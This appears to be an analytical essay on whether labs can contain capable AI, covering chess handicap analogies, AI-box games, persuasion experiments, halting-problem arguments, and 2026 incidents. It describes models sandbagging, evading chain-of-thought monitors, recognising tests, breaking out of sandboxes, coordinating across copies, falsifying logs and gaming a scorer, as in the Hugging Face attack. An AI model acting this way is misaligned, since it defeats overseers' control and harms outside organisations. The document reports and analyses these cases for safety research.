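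The LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (October 2025) considers whether these games are relevant to AI control. Its author downloaded games from Lichess and sorted them by handicap, speed and the human player's rating. Leela's handicaps ranged from missing two knights to missing a queen and both rooks. In the author's experience, Leela overcomes its disadvantage more often than not. But the data probably make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. One reader suggests that people give up more readily in unrated games.

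The weaker player does considerably better with more time. When Leela starts without its queen, Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses fast games but wins slower ones. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a message saying that Grandmaster Joel Benjamin led 4–3 before the final game of a slow match against Leela without a knight. A laboratory can also give its guards more time, at least for the most important decisions, though every delay gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

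Chess exaggerates the AI's advantages in some ways. Leela's developers can train it on hundreds of thousands of games, and losing does it no harm. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an essay by advocates of control, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which argues that a contained AI would be in a much worse position because it would know less about the measures against it, would have little chance to practise, and could end up much worse off if caught. A human chess player also can't call in colleagues, change the rules or switch the opponent off, as people containing an AI can.

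In other ways chess makes defence look too easy. Both players can see the whole board and neither can invent a new kind of move, whereas the owners of a real computer network may not know all the ways through it, and guards may not notice that a contest has begun. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says the games don't settle much about containment, and it mostly agrees with supporters of control about whether an AI near human level could escape. The games are better evidence against the common intuition that someone with a large enough advantage in resources can't lose to a cleverer opponent.

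### Persuading the guards

The people who guard an AI are part of its containment, so it may be able to get out by talking to them. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. He looked for people who thought developers could keep a superhuman AI sealed in a computer, and who couldn't imagine it persuading them to release it. He played the AI and they played the gatekeeper, in a private text conversation lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for refusing to release him.

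Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in his first two AI-box games, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* reports that the two men persuaded their gatekeepers in many games, but not all.

The players in these first two games agreed to reveal only the result, so nobody else knows how Yudkowsky won. He wanted to prevent sceptics from reading the conversations and deciding that they would never have fallen for it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to a method that would work in a real laboratory or were responding to the game itself, for instance by rewarding a good performance. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and a handful of games with people he selected can't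 show how often real guards would give in.

The rules he wrote down after the second game favoured the AI in some respects. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, had sole power to release the AI and couldn't consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asked for a week to think, the players pretended that a week had passed. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, which discusses a later game that the AI player lost, points out that a real guard could think overnight and ask other people for advice. On the other hand, the AI player was only human and couldn't offer the gatekeeper anything real, and the gatekeeper could win just by saying no for two hours. Some gatekeepers still lost, which is a good reason not to give any one guard the power to release an AI.

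Stronger evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. The AI changed people's opinions more than every group of human persuaders did:

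| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

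The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also suggest that factual detail matters, while studies disagree about how much tailoring a message to the individual helps.

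In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no lasting effect on donations.

Moving someone's view of a policy by 13 points is much easier than persuading a guard to break a rule. The participants were talking to a stranger about something with little at stake for them, and nobody had told them to be suspicious. Guards would know the AI might be hostile, and they could refuse to discuss its release.

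But the coding agent may not need to ask for its release. It might only have to convince a busy reviewer that a software change is harmless, which it can do in the course of its ordinary work. The results here are more worrying, because participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with whether they thought the partner had lied. The effect fades in a few months, but that doesn't help much if the reviewer approves the change the same afternoon.

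The experiments also suggest that a laboratory could partly defend itself by limiting how much, and how fast, the agent writes to the people who make security decisions. This would remove the agent's measured advantage over the best human persuaders, but the guards would still face an opponent about as persuasive as an elite debater.

### The defender chooses the ground

Supporters of containment reply that these comparisons leave out most of what a laboratory can do. Its engineers control what the agent can see and reach, and they can test it in invented situations and shut it down. The advocates of control quoted above add that people testing the defences can try one attack after another, with help from AI and plenty of time to think, while the agent may not even be able to remember its failures. The less capable side may therefore be much better prepared.

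Chess gives some support to this reply. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 normal games beat the chess engine Leela on the ninth try when Leela started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces until Leela had few possible moves, then checked each one. A more capable opponent gains most from its ability when it has many options, so a defender who can remove options may not need to match that ability. A laboratory can remove options by giving the agent narrow tasks and few connections.

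The same restrictions make the agent less useful, however. A laboratory that wants original research from it has to let it read widely, run experiments and propose things its engineers wouldn't have thought of, which restores many of the options the restrictions took away. Some of the advocates' other arguments depend on how current AI works. They expect to catch much of an AI's plotting because it has to do its longer reasoning in words people can read, and they hope to impose similar limits on later systems that don't have to reason this way. And a laboratory benefits from choosing the AI's environment only if it sets up the barriers correctly, which the containment failures of 2026 showed that developers can't take for granted.

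Shlegeris's view that control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models fits the gradual decline in the Elo illustration. If containment weakens gradually, it may still stop some attempts after it is no longer reliable. This is a good argument for keeping the barriers in place, but not for giving the AI more dangerous work because they are there. If the AI will be running anyway, a defence that stops half of all attempts is much better than none, but it is a poor reason to switch on an AI that could otherwise have stayed off.

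Supporters can also accept that containment will eventually fail and still value it for delaying the failure until a later, more capable model. In the illustration, a 400-point positional advantage gives the defender an even chance against an opponent 400 points stronger, rather than only against an equal. The laboratory can use every model in between at lower risk than it could without the advantage. If those models do valuable safety research, the delay could matter a great deal. But the AI that eventually escapes will also be more capable than the one that would have escaped earlier, so the delay helps only if people are better prepared by then.

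The fragility argument is therefore strong against any plan to contain ever more capable AI with the same defences, and much weaker against a plan to use AI near human level for a limited time. To follow the second plan safely, a laboratory has to know roughly how large a capability gap its position can offset, and stop before the gap grows larger than that. Chess players know what a rook is worth because they have won and lost an enormous number of games. A laboratory can't risk losing even a few times, so it has to estimate the value of its position in some other way.

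## Whether containment can be proved or tested

A laboratory can try to prove mathematically how strong its barriers are, or to measure their strength by attacking them in tests. A proof would cover every attack that its assumptions allow for, including attacks nobody has thought of. Some computer scientists argue that no such proof is possible for a superintelligence.

### The halting problem

The argument starts from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which by reading them. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that conjecture has gone unproved for more than 250 years.

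Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads another program's code and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own code as input. If H's answer is "halts", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. When the programmer gives the contrary program its own code, H is wrong whichever answer it gives, so H cannot exist.

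Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI. They imagine a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D and works out whether running R on D would harm people. They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
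2. It does something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if the first one finishes, and T can do no harm by itself because it runs in isolation. Therefore:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T halts on I

A checker that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could also be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and wipes a hospital's records if it finds one. To decide whether that program is harmful, the checker would have to settle the conjecture. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so no such checker can exist.

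Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence by also assuming that such an AI could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking the AI would then mean checking every program it might run, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable". They add that, by a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent either.

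### Blocking whatever nobody can verify

This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it run in every other case. A laboratory that only wants to be safe does not need to meet the second requirement.

Suppose a laboratory's checker can output "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and the laboratory blocks every program not labelled "safe". The checker is sound if it never labels a harmful program "safe", and complete if it labels every harmless program "safe". The theorem shows that no checker can be both sound and complete for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a checker that is sound and incomplete.

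A simple sound checker for programs like HaltHarm would reject anything that contains the harmful command. It would reject the Goldbach program even if the search runs forever and the hospital's records are never in danger. That is an error, but the laboratory loses only the use of a harmless program. A checker that always answered "cannot tell" would also be sound, but useless. A sound checker's practical value depends on how much useful work it can approve.

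The 2021 paper leaves some room for imperfect containment. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), calls containment impossible in principle, whereas the published abstract says this of "total containment". The published version adds that people can find approximate solutions to incomputable problems, so the best case is a very small but positive error rate. It doesn't distinguish between blocking a harmless program and approving a harmful one, though a laboratory can tolerate many more errors of the first kind.

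Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an application won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. The worry is reasonable, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle it.

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the mathematics but argues that developers need to know about particular programs, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented, though no method can do this for all software.

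CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence has to run arbitrary programs, because developers could in principle build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to do for reasons.

The point about particular programs refutes the claim that mathematics rules out safe AI. The suggestion about arbitrary programs helps less with a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new ones. CSER also recommends writing code that is easier to verify, but developers train the most capable AI systems instead of writing them line by line. CSER warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk. The main obstacle to proving the laboratory's agent harmless is therefore practical, since nobody knows how to define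 "harmless" precisely enough for such a system, let alone how to verify it.

### Proofs about the barrier

It is easier to prove something about the barrier than about the AI behind it. People write the software that separates the agent's computer from the rest of the network, and they can keep it small. Engineers might be able to prove that this software passes messages only to one reviewer's screen. The proof would hold however clever the agent was, because it would not depend on how the agent thinks. Within its limits, this is a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry about strategies the designers never thought of.

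However, a proof of this kind assumes that the hardware behaves as the engineers described it, that somebody installed the verified version and set it up correctly, and that there is no other way out. It also doesn't cover what people do with the messages that get through. If an engineer reads code the agent wrote, finds it convincing and installs it on the company's servers, the agent has affected the outside world even though the proof still holds.

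Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point when they discuss Bostrom's view that even minimal communication with a superintelligence can't be completely safe. They mention a proposal to let the AI answer only yes-or-no questions. This restricts it a great deal, since ten answers can convey only one of 1,024 possible messages, but nobody can get useful software from a coding agent that way.

The laboratory could ask the agent to supply a proof with every program it writes, use a small trusted program to check the proof, and discard the agent's program if the check fails. This could work well for a routine that only has to sort a list. It would be much harder for a new training method, and it makes little sense for advice about which research to pursue. A proof needs a precise specification of what the work must do, and engineers are least able to write one in advance for the agent's most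 valuable work.

### What a test has to assume

When laboratories can't prove that containment will hold, they depend on tests. Advocates of control claim that containment is easier to evaluate than alignment, because developers need to measure only what an AI can do, not what it would choose to do. Developers can have a red team of people or AI systems try to get past the safeguards. If the red team fails, developers infer that the AI would fail too.

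That inference depends on three assumptions:

- The AI shows its full ability in tests.
- The red team is at least as inventive as the AI.
- The results carry over to the next model.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers have known for some time that AI models sometimes notice when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, that in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

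*EvalDetectBench* measures how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked twelve models to classify 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers' models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

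These scores measure an ability that researchers asked the models to use, so they don't show how often a model would notice a test unprompted or act differently because of it. They also rely on the models answering honestly, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues acknowledge.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They seem to have mistaken the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases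 only approximately matched the real ones.

The more worrying pattern appears in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested two Anthropic models in a situation that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when a line at the start of the task said that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment was a few days' work on a single situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

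Anthropic also looks inside its models for test awareness that may not show up in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model look safer or less safe.

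These problems weaken tests of alignment more than tests of containment. A red team that asks a model to attack a barrier needs the model to try its hardest, but doesn't need it to believe that the exercise is real. The main danger for containment tests is therefore sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

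OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, says that Astra could sandbag without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms of its own accord. But it weakens the advocates' claim. A test reveals what an AI can do only if the AI is willing to show it, so measuring capabilities requires some knowledge of the AI's motives.

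Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that models detected an evaluation about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. Yet OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published that December, warns that small inconsistencies can still reveal a simulation, and that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. A control test can avoid some of this problem by openly asking the model to attack, but making the test more realistic won't make a reluctant model try.

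### A red team as inventive as the AI

Failed attacks provide some statistical evidence that containment works. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, a laboratory can be about 95 per cent confident that similar attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the agent would look for a weakness that the red team would never consider, another 3,000 failures would provide almost no evidence about it.

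Developers increasingly use AI to widen the search for ways a model might misbehave. OpenAI gives what it calls auditor agents a large amount of computing power for this search. The auditors can change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were in their way and trying to cross the boundary of a restricted environment to recover lost data. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

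AI testers can find serious failures that fixed tests miss. But in these examples, the models were mostly taking shortcuts to finish their work. A scheming model would have reason to hide its best attack from an auditor, and nobody can count the failures auditors missed.

The best available attacker for testing containment will often be the new model itself, since no older model is as capable. A red team without the new model may be less inventive than the model it leaves out. If the laboratory includes the model, the result depends on it making a real effort. Assuming that it will may be no safer than assuming that a red team without it is inventive enough.

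### Reading the chain of thought

The third assumption, that results carry over to the next model, has recently failed for chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the most important safeguards. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Monitors can read it for signs of plotting, which is useful as long as the model needs to reason in writing and can't easily disguise what it writes.

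Early in 2026 the evidence was reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models were told to control the wording of their chain of thought, for example by reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI found this encouraging, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it.

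Later models were much better at it. On shorter chains of thought, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these success rates from OpenAI's tests:

| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure isn't directly comparable, because models are less able to control longer chains. But the three figures in the table are comparable, and a laboratory that had used GPT-5.5's results to plan for Astra would have been badly wrong.

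The apparent effect of training has changed too. The study from early 2026 found that one kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, reduced this control more than tenfold. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning can increase it. They also found that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their basic training improves. They caution that both measures are imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

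OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. According to Financial Express, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging and may well reflect better alignment. But if the flags depend partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought, a model that reveals less of its reasoning there would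 also receive fewer of them.

The trend continued with the next release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz notes that monitors could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

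Changes in design could make matters worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it out. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared other companies would go further and eventually build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

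Some unreleased models may already be harder to read than the public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, says the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for their monitors. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and doesn't say how often this happens or under what conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether the models did it spontaneously or because researchers asked them to. In the replies Axios printed, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither reply confirms or denies the claim about hidden reasoning. The claim fits the direction of the published results but goes well beyond them, and it would be unwise to rely on it much without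 documents.

### Allowing for error

Supporters of containment can reply that engineers rarely have perfect tests and compensate by leaving a safety margin. A laboratory could assume that its agent is considerably more capable than the tests suggest. In the Elo illustration, if the tests might understate the agent's ability by 400 points, the laboratory should insist on a position worth 1,600 points instead of 1,200.

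It can make the same kind of allowance for the chain of thought. If the other barriers would hold even when monitoring the agent's reasoning reveals nothing, the agent's ability to disguise that reasoning matters much less, and anything the monitor does catch is extra protection.

It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Success at controlling the chain of thought rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent between Sol and Astra, so a margin that looks generous for one model may be too small for its successor. OpenAI accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Larger margins also mean tighter restrictions, and at some point the agent will no longer be useful enough to justify the remaining risk.

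Supporters also recommend testing with the strongest model available. OpenAI already does this to defend against misuse, using its latest internal AI attackers to look for ways around a model's refusals. For containment, developers could train a copy of the new model to break through the barriers, rewarding it whenever it succeeds. This would make it harder for the copy to hold back, because the training would reinforce any success, even an accidental one. It is less clear that this would work on a model that understood the training and was determined to hide an ability. Testing with other companies' models would also be useful, since they are less likely to share any hidden aims the new model has, though they may be less capable.

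Even an unreliable red team is useful when it succeeds, because a successful attack shows that the barrier has a hole, whatever the attacker's motives. The engineers can then fix the hole or keep the agent switched off. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the barrier is sound. Tests are therefore better at showing when a laboratory must not deploy an AI than when it safely can.

Testing containment with the strongest model is itself risky, because the laboratory must contain that model during the test. Mills attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models that were working on a cybersecurity evaluation.

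## What the failures of test containment in 2026 show

The hack of Hugging Face was the most serious of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents got out of a test or went far beyond what it allowed. People have attributed these cases to badly built barriers, to agents that had become too capable for the barriers, or to agents with the wrong goals. Better barriers would solve the first problem and might keep up with the second, but they would not correct the agents' goals.

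### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the models without many of their usual safeguards to see what they could do. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the models off the internet.

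According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training first found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other in May. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the affected system, but the people leading that work did not know the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and within about a day the agents were in contact again.

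METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what happened next, with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

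The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of its research computers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, counts this takeover by itself as a significant loss of control.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. As Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

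### Other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 that the company reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The three models involved reacted differently as signs emerged that their targets were real:

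- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It eventually recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

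Anthropic notes that this would fit a pattern of newer models behaving better, but it cautions against concluding much from three incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so these runs are evidence about how agents use the access they have, not about whether barriers hold.

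Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, also counts a case at Meta among five that the three companies disclosed in July and August.

In an October experiment with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to obtain official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the maths benchmark involved. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything. Trajectory Labs identified the model, but Epoch AI could not confirm the identification.

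In November, OpenAI disclosed a smaller case, which Hindustan Times also describes. One of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training the model to resist malicious instructions caused this behaviour.

The four cases with the most detail differ in how much stood between the agents and the internet:

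| Who ran the test | Internet access | Who noticed the activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, until agents got round the block | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI | Open on purpose | AISI, within about three days |
| Trajectory Labs | Open, with limits added later | Epoch AI |

Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier that was there from the start to keep them offline.

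### The case for blaming the engineers

The least dramatic explanation is that companies ran dangerous tests carelessly. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI's models escaped because the company had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, with no outside oversight. She proposes remedies that lawmakers might apply to any careless firm: mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to others.

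Klonick also warns about self-serving hype. She argues that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement ahead of its sale of shares to the public, because it described the company's models as so capable that they had fought their way out. Lawmakers who accept that description may choose dramatic measures such as kill switches and neglect duller ones.

The technical reports that came out in August support much of the argument she made in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during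 ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and supporting software.

OpenAI obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for, and outsiders have not confirmed them. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full investigation, says that the agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of safeguards out of scope.

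Carelessness explains Anthropic's incidents quite well. Claude had open access to the internet and got into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Carelessness explains the attack on Hugging Face less well. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. After the security team closed one route, the agents found others.

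OpenAI could have made the sandbox tighter. One reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay about the investigation, asks why the company didn't just cut off internet access. OpenAI wanted the agents to be able to install software for their tasks, which required some connection to its other systems. A laboratory can remove such connections, but then it has to supply in advance everything the agent might need, or accept a narrower test.

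Klonick's warning about hype is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's first account. It applies less to the later evidence, some of which comes from sources that don't sell models. AISI, for example, is a public body, and its report that agents deceived strangers makes its own precautions look inadequate.

### The case for blaming rising capability

Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, puts more weight on what AI can now do. He compares AI models to genies that grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. People can never specify a goal completely, so an AI may always find an unwelcome way to meet it, and forbidding one way leaves others. Schneier, a security expert, thinks many models could have carried out the attack, including smaller ones with better supporting software. He concludes that all attempts at control are futile and that defenders need the best AI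 for themselves.

Schneier is discussing controls other than containment, such as limits on who may use a model, export restrictions, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research. He expects them to fail because most apply in only one country and don't reach models that people run on their own computers. Neither problem arises when a laboratory guards its own model on its own machines.

His more general point, that precautions can become outdated quickly, has good support. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

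In the July attack, the agents also shared discoveries and divided up the work, a capability that laboratories may miss if they test agents one at a time. One agent that was running low on its computing budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and more of its budget left. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone.

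Hundreds of copies of a model worked together against their restrictions soon after making contact, even though they had separate tasks and were not supposed to know about each other. This supports a basic rule of AI control, that a laboratory should not trust one copy of a model to guard another. OpenAI thinks the habit may have carried over from training that taught agents to cooperate. Because agents can combine their efforts, a laboratory that compares its guards with a single agent could badly underestimate the capability gap between the guards and the agents they are meant to contain.

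### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to their test, and Schneier assumed the same. Wijk and colleagues concluded differently, finding that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way.

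The agents then put most of their effort into fooling the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small, easily visible falsifications, apparently to test the technique. All this was unnecessary, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

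The agents were trying to pass a test and showed little sign of wanting power over people. Many were working on tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs have this problem. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It also found that during an earlier training run, agents had probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools more and more often, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour.

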